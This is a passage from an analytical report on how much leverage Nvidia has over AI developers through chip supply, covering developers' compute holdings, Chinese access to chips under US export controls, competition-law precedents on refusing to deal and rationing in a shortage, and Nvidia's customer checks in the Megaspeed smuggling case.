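| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | Nvidia chips in its own data centres | 24% |

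These are median estimates, and some are very uncertain. The range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. But even at the low end of its range, each of the five had several times the computing power that the example needs, so Nvidia could not have stopped any of them from doing a run of that size by refusing to sell it more chips.

A developer that received no new chips would still have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers to make room for a large training run, because its existing chips are already in use. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI found in earlier work that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

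Google is the least exposed to a refusal. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch AI attributes this lead to the TPUs Google designs. Google also buys Nvidia chips, but its frontier models don't depend on them.

Anthropic could also continue without Nvidia. At the end of 2025 it had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at one campus in Indiana. If those chips worked as efficiently as the H100s in the example, they would finish the run in 29 days. In April 2026 Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright.

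OpenAI relies far more on Nvidia. Its cloud contracts with Google and Amazon could give it access to other chips, but moving most of its work to them would take time. Its best protection is that Nvidia would find it hard to cut OpenAI off without also cutting off Microsoft and Oracle.

Meta and xAI own most of the chips they use, and Nvidia cannot take back a chip that it has sold. If Nvidia refused to sell them more, they could keep training on the chips they own, but they would fall behind over time. A competitor that started with the same computing power and grew as fast as OpenAI, which roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, would have about four times theirs after a year.

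These five companies are not a fair sample, because a developer that failed for lack of chips would not be on a list of the largest users. The list therefore cannot show how often that happens. The first column of the run-length table is the realistic one for a new company, which has no chips of its own, no parent with a data centre and little credit.

### Renting after a refusal

A refused developer would probably turn first to cloud providers, which together have a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers above used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100 equivalents were operating then, and the example run needs less than 1% of them.

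Companies already use the rest to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller language models, and do work in fields such as biology and robotics. A developer that wants this capacity has to outbid them. The example run takes about 347 million chip-hours, so every extra dollar of hourly rent per chip adds roughly $350 million to its cost. A large developer could pay that, but a startup might not be able to.

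Anthropic's agreement with xAI shows that a company with enough money can get computing capacity without queuing for Nvidia's chips, even from a direct competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. A cluster the size of Colossus 1 would complete the example run in 48 days. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

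Nvidia could stop a developer from renting computing power only if cloud providers agreed to turn the developer away, and the largest providers have little reason to agree. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculates, from analysts' estimates and Nvidia's statements, that these five companies provided around half of the revenue from Nvidia's main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia would risk a large part of its income if it threatened to stop supplying Microsoft unless Microsoft stopped serving OpenAI. It has more leverage over neoclouds, which may depend on it for both chips and credit.

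Nvidia can, however, stop other companies' deliveries. In late November 2026 it told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with that month's US export rule. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times report, reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Huang returned as chief executive that week, and people with knowledge of the matter saw little sign that the company would become less strict.

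One of the companies affected was Aolani, a Singapore cloud provider that planned to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance was considering leaving the deal. Nvidia was responding to the law, not choosing among customers for commercial reasons. But a similar instruction could affect a developer whose cloud provider had not yet received its machines, though it would not affect machines already in operation.

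A refused developer may also find it harder to rent computing power in the future. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. Epoch AI presents this only as a naive illustration, and growth rates could easily change. If something like it happened, a refused developer would find much less capacity to rent, because its competitors would own or have under contract most of the world's computing power.

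### Chinese developers

Developers in China are the hardest test because they face a legal ban, which is stricter than a refusal by Nvidia. US rules prohibit exporting Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies. The United States allows sales of the older H200, but China has in effect blocked most imports to encourage its own chipmakers.

Chinese developers have got around the ban by renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026, and by using chips smuggled into China. Together, these chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute", according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a further fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new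 chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The two estimates may rest on some of the same data, so their agreement is only modest support for either.

**How researchers estimate smuggling.** Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approaches the number from two directions:

1. *Chips leaving legal channels.* Epoch AI collected the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, on the assumption that about a quarter comes to light. The result was about 530,000.
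2. *Chips on sale in China.* It multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a middleman. The result was about 700,000.

A weighted blend of the two gives 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the computing power inside China. Much of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If only a tenth of smuggling is detected, the total is far higher.

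The list of known cases is also uncertain. Megaspeed, Nvidia's Singapore cloud partner, accounts for around 111,000 of the H100 equivalents on it, because Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. If so, the list's total falls by more than a third, although Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of these chips had gone to China.

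Epoch AI's third and the Institute for Progress's fifth are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Epoch AI's total stops at the end of 2025 and excludes computing power rented abroad. The institute's total is much larger, at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including about 1 million from remote access, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute's fifth therefore represents more chips than Epoch AI's third.

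Estimates of rented computing power also vary. In mid-November 2026, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put the rented share of China's supply at two-fifths. About a week later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at a fifth. The second article also estimates that rented chips make up about a third of what China can use for frontier training, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third is about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, eight times what the example run needs, though several companies share it.

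A model's weights can retain traces of the hardware used to train it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group and found signs of Blackwell chips in the best-known ones, Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. This doesn't show that a developer broke the law, because the chips may have been in Malaysia. It also doesn't show that the developer used only Blackwell chips.

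The ban has not stopped Chinese developers from training models close to the frontier. They are six and a half months behind, with about a sixteenth of the computing power available in the United States. Part of the explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. This saves a lot of computation, but someone else has to build the more capable model first. A developer short of chips can follow the frontier this way, but it is much less clear that it could lead.

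Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier partly because they kept getting Nvidia's chips, so their progress doesn't show that developers can do without Nvidia. Their main domestic alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei looks stronger by market share, with 28% of China's AI chip market in the first half of 2026 to Nvidia's 34%, according to IDC figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But those figures count chips and not what each can do, and they cover a market where Nvidia cannot legally sell its best products.

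The November export rule will show what happens when renting becomes harder too. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule actually stops, it will delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would cause a delay of five to six months. These estimates cover only computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the delay in model capabilities to be shorter.

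Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites one unnamed source who said the restrictions could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which was due in November, into 2027. The model was already late and the rule took effect only on 19 November, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the delay. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

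A delay of that length could put a small company out of business. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek are not profitable, and Hindustan Times reports that such companies must keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial research firm Morningstar called stalling "an existential risk" for them. Alibaba and Tencent have other income and large stocks of Nvidia chips, so they can wait out the same loss of supply.

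A US export ban also covers many more suppliers than a refusal by Nvidia would. It applies to AMD as well as Nvidia, and in November the US extended it to many overseas companies that rent out chips. An American or European developer that Nvidia refused could still turn to Google, Amazon, AMD and the whole rental market. If the developer could pay, it should lose less time than the Chinese developers have.

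### Other companies with a hold on developers

TSMC has a wider reach than Nvidia because it manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If it stopped, the supply of nearly all new accelerators would stop. In November, when the US government closed an exemption for chip manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. But TSMC deals with the companies that design chips. It can't easily single out a developer that rents computing power, because the same chips serve every tenant in the data center.

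**Memory makers** supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A chip designer cannot sell accelerators without it, so a refusal by a memory maker, like one by TSMC, would affect all of the designer's customers at once. The supply of this memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started to make an older generation of it, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

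**Cloud providers** can act against a particular developer more easily than Nvidia can. They know who their customers are, and depending on the contract, they may be able to end access to chips that are already running. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. Anthropic's two main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, also develop AI models. If Google ended a lease, Anthropic would lose chips it was already using, whereas a refusal by Nvidia would only deny it future ones. Anthropic could still turn to Amazon, so Google doesn't have a veto either.

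**Investors and lenders** decide whether a developer can pay for the computing it needs. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A single investor usually can't stop a developer that others want to fund. But if a company's last model disappointed, investors may all refuse to fund it, even without agreeing to do so.

Nvidia is unusual because it sells chips, invests in companies and guarantees other companies' debts. A developer with plenty of cash or a wealthy parent company can look for a better offer on each of these separately. A developer that needs Nvidia's guarantee to get a building has less choice, and may have to accept a condition about whose chips go into it, as OpenAI did in Ohio.

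## What the law requires of a dominant seller in a shortage

A company may generally choose its customers. The best-known American statement of this rule is the Supreme Court's 1919 decision in *United States v. Colgate*. Prosecutors charged Colgate, a soap maker, under the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute, for refusing to supply dealers who sold below its recommended prices. The Court ruled for Colgate, holding that a private manufacturer could choose whom to deal with as long as it had no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly.

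Under that rule, Nvidia could turn away an AI developer because it doubted the developer would pay, because it preferred another customer, or for no stated reason. The law limits this freedom mainly when the seller is dominant and its refusal damages competition. American and European courts set that limit differently. Contract law also requires sellers to ration fairly, but only in certain kinds of shortage.

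### American limits on refusing to deal

*Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951) concerned the only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, which reached almost every family in the city. When a radio station opened nearby, the newspaper refused advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on the station. Many of them could not do without the newspaper, so they stayed off the radio. The Supreme Court found an attempt to monopolise and upheld an order against the practice, holding that the newspaper's right to choose its advertisers did not allow it to refuse them in order to destroy a competitor.

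In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller rival owned the fourth. They had sold a joint ticket for years before the larger company ended the arrangement. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. A jury awarded the rival $2.5 million, which antitrust law tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The larger company had given up sales and annoyed skiers without a good business reason, which suggested that it was willing to accept short-term losses to weaken its rival.

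*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made such claims harder to win. Verizon owned New York's local telephone network, and a telecommunications statute required it to share the network with competitors. Verizon filled their orders late, and a customer of one competitor sued. The Court rejected the claim because Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its delays did not suggest that it was giving up profitable business to harm a rival, and because regulators were already supervising the sharing. The Court described *Aspen* as close to the outer limit of liability and warned that forced sharing would turn judges into central planners who had to set prices and quantities.

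Which precedent applies to Nvidia depends on the customer. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips and design competing ones, so cutting them off would be a refusal to supply a rival. *Trinko* makes a claim on that basis difficult, although years of voluntary sales would help the customer. If Nvidia delayed a developer's order because the developer had also bought from AMD, *Lorain Journal* would be the closer case. If Nvidia simply preferred another developer, none of these decisions would give the developer it passed over a claim.

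A shortage also removes useful evidence of motive. The ski company lost money by refusing to deal, and the Court inferred its motive from that loss. When orders exceed supply, Nvidia can move a customer back in the queue and sell the same chips to someone else, so it loses nothing and a court can infer little. A threat of delay is also more believable in a shortage, since carrying it out would cost Nvidia almost nothing.

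Anyone suing Nvidia would also have to show that it has enough market power, which depends on how a court defines the market. Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*, which relays a Bloomberg report from March 2026, cites estimates that put Nvidia's share above 80%. Its share is somewhat above half of AI computing power if the market includes the chips that Google and Amazon design. American courts seldom find monopoly power at a share of about half, though a claim of attempted monopolisation, as in *Lorain Journal*, can succeed with less. European courts presume dominance from a share of 50%.

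### European law and the 1973 oil crisis

European law requires more of a dominant company. Article 102 of the EU's treaty, formerly Article 86, prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The leading case on cutting off a customer is *United Brands v Commission* (1978). United Brands sold Chiquita bananas and had 40–45% of the market. The European Court of Justice held that this share, combined with the company's other advantages, made it dominant. United Brands stopped supplying Olesen, a Danish distributor, after Olesen took part in an advertising campaign for a rival brand.

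The Court held that a dominant firm may not cut off a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. It also treated unequal conditions as an abuse if they put some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. The Court reduced United Brands' fine from one million to 850,000 units of account, the European currency unit of the time, because the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had failed to prove that the company's prices were excessive.

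Olesen lost its supply in a market with plenty of bananas. The closest European precedent for rationing comes from the Netherlands, where petrol ran short after oil producers cut output in November 1973. ABG, a purchasing cooperative for independent petrol sellers, had bought 81% of its petrol from BP in the previous year. BP then cut its deliveries to ABG far more than its deliveries to others. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 April 1977* (1977) compared the five months of the crisis with the average for the previous 12 months:

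| BP's customers | Reduction in deliveries |
|---|---|
| All customers except ABG | 13% |
| Other wholesalers without a contract | 29% |
| ABG | 74% |

The Commission also calculated what equal treatment would have meant:

1. In the year before the crisis, ABG received about 26% of the petrol BP delivered in the Netherlands.
2. During the crisis, BP delivered 163,742 cubic metres in total.
3. ABG's share at the old proportion would have been about 43,000 cubic metres.
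4. ABG received about 15,800, so it was short by about 27,200.

The Commission found that BP had abused a dominant position. It said a dominant supplier must allocate what it has "to its several buyers on an equitable basis" and may treat them differently only for objective reasons. It imposed no fine, partly because the crisis had made it hard for BP to judge what cuts were necessary.

The Commission concluded that the shortage had made each petrol refiner in the Netherlands dominant over its regular customers. In normal times, those customers could have switched between several large refiners. During the shortage, each refiner was struggling to supply its own customers and had no reason to compete for anyone else's. By the same logic, Nvidia could be dominant over its regular customers even with a modest overall market share, as long as AMD, Google and Amazon had no chips to spare.

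BP challenged the decision, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in Case 77/77 *BP v Commission* (1978). BP had ended its supply contract with ABG in November 1972, a year before the crisis, so the Court regarded ABG as an occasional customer and found that BP was entitled to supply its regular customers first. The Court said that a duty to cut every customer's supplies by the same proportion, regardless of existing commitments, would have to come from rules made by European or national authorities. It did not decide whether BP had been dominant.

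The Commission had already accepted part of this argument for another supplier. Gulf cut its deliveries to ABG by 89% and those to its other customers by 32%, yet the Commission cleared Gulf because ABG had bought only small amounts from it, most of them in just two months. The Commission and the Court disagreed mainly about what kind of customer ABG was to BP. Equal treatment would also have hurt BP's other customers, since making up ABG's shortfall would have meant cutting their deliveries by about 18%.

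A new AI developer gets little help from this case. Even the Commission's idea of a fair division based each buyer's share of the petrol on past purchases, so a company that bought no chips last year would be entitled to none. A developer whose needs had grown fivefold would receive a share based on its old size. A long-standing cloud provider would have a stronger claim if Nvidia suddenly cut its deliveries far more than those of similar customers, but it would still have to answer any objective reason Nvidia gave, such as an unfinished building.

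### When contract law requires fair rationing

Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that nearly every US state has adopted, excuses a seller who cannot deliver as promised. If the seller can still fill part of its orders, it must divide what it has in a way that is "fair and reasonable" and tell its buyers how much they will receive. The State Bar of Michigan summarises this as a duty to allocate across the seller's customer base.

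Suppose a factory owes 60,000 chips to Customer A and 40,000 to Customer B, but a fire leaves it able to make only 50,000. Dividing them in proportion to the orders would give A 30,000 and B 20,000. The section also lets the seller include regular customers who have no current contract. If Customer C usually buys 25,000, each customer could receive 40% of its normal amount: 24,000 for A, 16,000 for B and 10,000 for C. The law does not require exact proportions, so another division could also be fair.

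The Maine Legislature's *§2-615. Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions* applies the duty only when an event has made performance "impracticable" and both sides had assumed when they made the contract that the event would not happen. The duty also applies when obeying a government order prevents delivery. The official commentary gives war, an embargo and the unforeseen shutdown of a major source of supply as examples. According to the commentary, a rise in the market price is not in itself an excuse, because buyers and sellers agree on fixed prices to deal with that risk.

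A surge in demand therefore probably does not trigger the section. When customers order 150 chips from a company that can make 100, the company can still make 100. If it promised all 150, it may be in breach of contract. Nvidia would also find it hard to argue that nobody expected the present shortage, at least for contracts made after August 2026, when it told investors that supply would limit its growth.

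Nvidia would have a better argument under the section if a supplier suddenly failed. If an earthquake stopped production at TSMC, for example, Nvidia could ask to be excused from part of its orders and would then have to ration fairly. The November 2026 export rule could also excuse late deliveries to Southeast Asia, because the section covers good-faith compliance with a government order even if the order later proves invalid. A buyer outside the rule's scope might reply that Nvidia stopped more shipments than the rule required.

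The section protects only the parties to a sale. A developer that has sent Nvidia a forecast but no purchase order has no contract to enforce, and one that rents from a cloud provider must rely on its lease. Sellers can also reserve more freedom in their terms, such as the right to change delivery dates in a shortage.

### The claim that Nvidia punishes customers who deal with rivals

In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some buyers feared Nvidia would delay their deliveries if it learned they were also dealing with its competitors. The main source was Groq, a startup that made chips for running AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers* relays Groq's claim that, out of this fear, customers kept quiet about buying or designing other chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia is allegedly punishing customers with shipment delays*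 quotes Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, as saying that many would "disavow" their meetings with him if Nvidia heard about them.

Scott Herkelman, who ran AMD's graphics business until 2023, went further and called Nvidia a "GPU cartel," saying, "They just do not ship after a customer has ordered." He also claimed that Nvidia had learned not to put such things in writing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former AMD GPU head accuses Nvidia of being a 'GPU cartel'*. Herkelman had earlier managed Nvidia's gaming graphics business, but he left in 2015, years before the AI chip shortage, so he probably didn't see from the inside how Nvidia handled it.

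Both men worked for competitors, and neither named a customer whose delivery Nvidia had delayed. Ross described what buyers feared, which is weaker evidence than an order that arrived late. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross along with Groq's engineers.

More specific claims reached the US Department of Justice. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, relaying an August 2024 report by The Information, says officials had asked AMD and other rivals about complaints that Nvidia threatened customers who bought elsewhere. Some customers feared higher prices or fewer chips. One rival claimed that Nvidia limited how many chips a customer could buy unless it also bought other Nvidia products.

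Nvidia has denied the charge only in general terms. It told The Information that it wins on merit, follows all laws scrupulously and makes sure customers can choose whichever product suits them best. It had also said that it tries to allocate chips fairly and helps waiting customers find computing power elsewhere. These statements are inconsistent with a policy of punishment, but they do not explain any particular delay.

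Proof would have to come mostly from Nvidia's and its customers' records. Besides the dates when each customer ordered, was ready and received its chips, investigators would need to establish:

- when Nvidia learned that the customer was dealing with a competitor
- whether the delivery date changed soon afterwards, and what reason Nvidia's staff recorded
- whether customers who bought only from Nvidia, and were otherwise similar, had shorter waits.

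The main difficulty is telling whether customers waited longer because they dealt with a rival or because they weren't ready for the chips. Suppose customers who dealt with a rival waited nine months on average and others waited six. The gap might exist because more of the first group had unfinished buildings. If it fell to two weeks when investigators compared only customers who were ready, readiness would explain most of it. If it stayed at three months, Nvidia would need another explanation. An internal message ordering a delay because a customer had met with AMD would be much stronger evidence than any comparison of average waits.

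Nvidia has kept supplying OpenAI, Microsoft and Google despite their ties to competing chips, so it is unlikely to punish every customer that considers other chips. But it would lose the most by offending these three. A small cloud provider would be easier to punish and would have more reason to keep quiet about it, so investigators would learn more from small providers.

Selling chips on the condition that the customer buys something else raises a separate issue, which lawyers call tying. In October 2026, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, said that officials had explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. A court would ask whether the products are separate and whether the seller has enough power over one to force sales of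 the other. During a shortage, a company could pressure customers this way without refusing anyone, because they may value a promise of more chips above a discount.

To prove tying, the Justice Department would need evidence that a customer could get more chips only by taking networking equipment it would otherwise have bought elsewhere or not at all. A correlation between purchases of the two would not be enough, because customers that receive more chips need more equipment to connect them even if Nvidia sets no condition.

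### Where the investigations stood in late 2026

The American investigation began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. According to the NDTV report, officials recently asked about Nvidia's investments, acquisitions and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. They were also asking whether the $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would let Nvidia use the platform to harm its competitors. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The information came from two unnamed people, and Nvidia and the department declined to comment.

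On 12 November, Semafor reported that the Justice Department had an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia but did not say what the investigation covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. The report appeared hours after Huang resigned, but the investigation was already years old. Nvidia has also received subpoenas in criminal investigations of chip smuggling, where prosecutors regard it as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Those cases concern export law and would not establish whether Nvidia allocates chips unfairly.

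LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia risked an antitrust suit over its financing arrangements to help neoclouds buy its chips. Where a contract openly commits a site to Nvidia's systems, as in Ohio, such a case might be easier to prove than retaliation. A court would still have to decide whether these contracts closed off enough of the market to competitors.

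By September 2023, the European Commission was informally gathering views on possible abuses in the GPU market. That month, French officials raided a company they suspected of anticompetitive practices in graphics cards. *The Wall Street Journal* identified the company as Nvidia, but the French authority did not confirm the name. French officials had also asked companies in the market about Nvidia's prices and how the chip shortage affected them, according to Euro2day's *Στο αντιμονοπωλιακό μικροσκόπιο της ΕΕ η Nvidia*.

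In March 2026 Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said her officials were examining the whole AI supply chain, including cloud infrastructure and energy. Investor.bg still described a formal EU antitrust investigation as a future possibility and mentioned no French charges against Nvidia. If the Commission opened a case and found an abuse, it could fine Nvidia up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and order it to change its practices.

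China has gone further than the others. In 2020 its regulator approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, which makes equipment that connects chips in large clusters, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese firms. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law. It didn't say which obligations Nvidia had failed to meet, according to The Tech Portal's *China’s regulator finds Nvidia violated anti-monopoly law after preliminary probe* (2025).

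The law allows a fine of 1–10% of the previous year's revenue. If the regulator counted only Nvidia's sales in China, which were about $17 billion, the fine would be between $170 million and $1.7 billion. It would be much larger if worldwide sales counted. The announcement came during US–China trade talks in Madrid. In November 2025, the White House said that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. It is unclear whether the regulator has formally closed the Nvidia case.

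The Mellanox condition shows that an authority can impose a duty to supply when it approves a merger. But American export controls limit what Nvidia may sell in China, so Nvidia may be unable to obey both governments. The timing of the case suggests that China may have used it as leverage in trade talks, so the case is weak evidence about how Nvidia treats its customers.

### Decisions that competition law leaves alone

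Suppose two new developers with finished buildings each order 50,000 chips on the same day. Nvidia can deliver only 50,000 that year and sends them all to one developer because an executive likes its founders. The developer left without chips would have no obvious claim under American competition law, because neither developer makes chips or has bought from a rival of Nvidia. In Europe it could argue that Nvidia had treated equivalent customers differently, but it would have to prove that Nvidia was dominant and that the treatment put it at a competitive disadvantage. It would also have no history as a regular customer.

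Nvidia's choice could still decide which of the two developers trains a frontier model. Competition law does not require Nvidia to publish its reasons or to consider which developer would be more careful with a dangerous system. The Justice Department can demand internal documents, but it uses them to look for harm to competition and may close the case without publishing its findings. Competition law could even block an agreement among chip companies to favour careful developers.

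Competition cases also take much longer than a training run. ABG complained in January 1974, while petrol was still scarce. The Commission ruled in its favour more than three years later, and the Court annulled that ruling in 1978. A court can sometimes order a company to change its conduct while a case continues, but a developer seeking such an order would need strong evidence early, and Nvidia would hold most of it.

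ABG got help much sooner from the Dutch government. On 4 April 1974, three days after the office that had been finding petrol for ABG stopped, the economics ministry ordered nine oil companies to deliver 3,000 cubic metres a week to ABG. This was about 20% less than ABG normally needed, in line with the cut in consumption the government had asked of the whole country. The ministry could give the order without first finding that any company had abused its position.

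## Nvidia's checks on its customers and the Megaspeed case

Competition law deals with customers whom a dominant seller turns away, but a chip vendor can also do harm by supplying the wrong customer. Export law therefore gives vendors a reason to check a buyer's identity, owners and intentions. These are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term borrowed from banking. The best-documented test of Nvidia's checks is its business with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which the company denies.

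### What a vendor can learn before a sale

A vendor can ask whether the buyer is a working business, who controls it, who is paying, where the chips will go and who will use them. Some answers are easy to find. *New York Times* reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the company's directors were in China, according to Grunewald.

Ownership mattered because US rules generally let a company outside China rent chips to Chinese clients, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Loan terms can show control that doesn't appear in a company's ownership records. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which would have given Alibaba some control over that business without owning any of it.

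A vendor can also compare an order with the electricity available to run it. In another case that Grunewald describes, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. A seller who made this comparison would have had good reason to ask where the servers would be installed.

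End users are the hardest to check, because a cloud provider can name one set of tenants when it orders and sign up others later. Nvidia says its policy is to observe the sanctions lists of the Commerce and Treasury departments and the bans on certain end users, according to Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Checking names against a list catches only companies already on it, and the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its list until November 2026.

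### What it can see afterwards

After delivery, a vendor can visit a customer's site and compare the serial numbers of the chips there with those it shipped. This works only if the server makers in between record which chips went to which customer. Even then, a visit shows only where the chips are that day.

Inspectors need to open only some of the boxes if they can choose which ones. If a tenth of the boxes in a large warehouse are empty, an inspector who opens 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one empty one. The inspection proves very little if the customer chooses the 30.

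Location software can check chips between visits. Nvidia first sold its version, Fleet Intelligence, as a way for customers to monitor the health of their GPUs, but it can also locate them approximately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. By late November 2026 it covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. Such software needs a working, connected machine, so it would not find a chip still in its box.

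None of these methods shows who is using a rented chip. A developer in Beijing can train a model on a server that is in Malaysia, where Nvidia expects it to be.

Resale makes tracing even harder, because hardware can pass through companies that a chip vendor wouldn't expect to be customers. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

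### Megaspeed's rise

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake that year. She was little known in the AI and hardware industries, but Megaspeed committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips.

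World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that most of those chips came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The US government had blacklisted Inspur in 2023 on suspicion that it used American technology to modernise China's armed forces. The subsidiary's sales may have been lawful, but Nvidia could have seen, without an intelligence agency's help, that a new company with Chinese origins was buying in bulk from a supplier with a blacklisted parent.

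Nvidia nevertheless made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, and Grunewald is puzzled by how quickly it did so. The status is a public mark of approval and reportedly brings priority access to chips. Aperia, one of Nvidia's first cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has also come under suspicion. Its chief executive is on trial in Singapore, accused of running a smuggling operation, and has pleaded not guilty.

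The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments that Raj cites in *Explained*. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. The Commerce Department didn't blacklist Megaspeed at the time.

Nvidia has given more than one reason for the ban. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's shipments until it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Huang said general counsel Tim Teter then stopped sales, according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

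But in about August 2026, Teter had told a White House official that Nvidia dropped Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The *New York Times* investigation did not appear until October 2025, four months after the ban. The request for sales records had come only a month before the ban, so government pressure may have mattered as much as either reason.

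### The missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia located about 86,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request.

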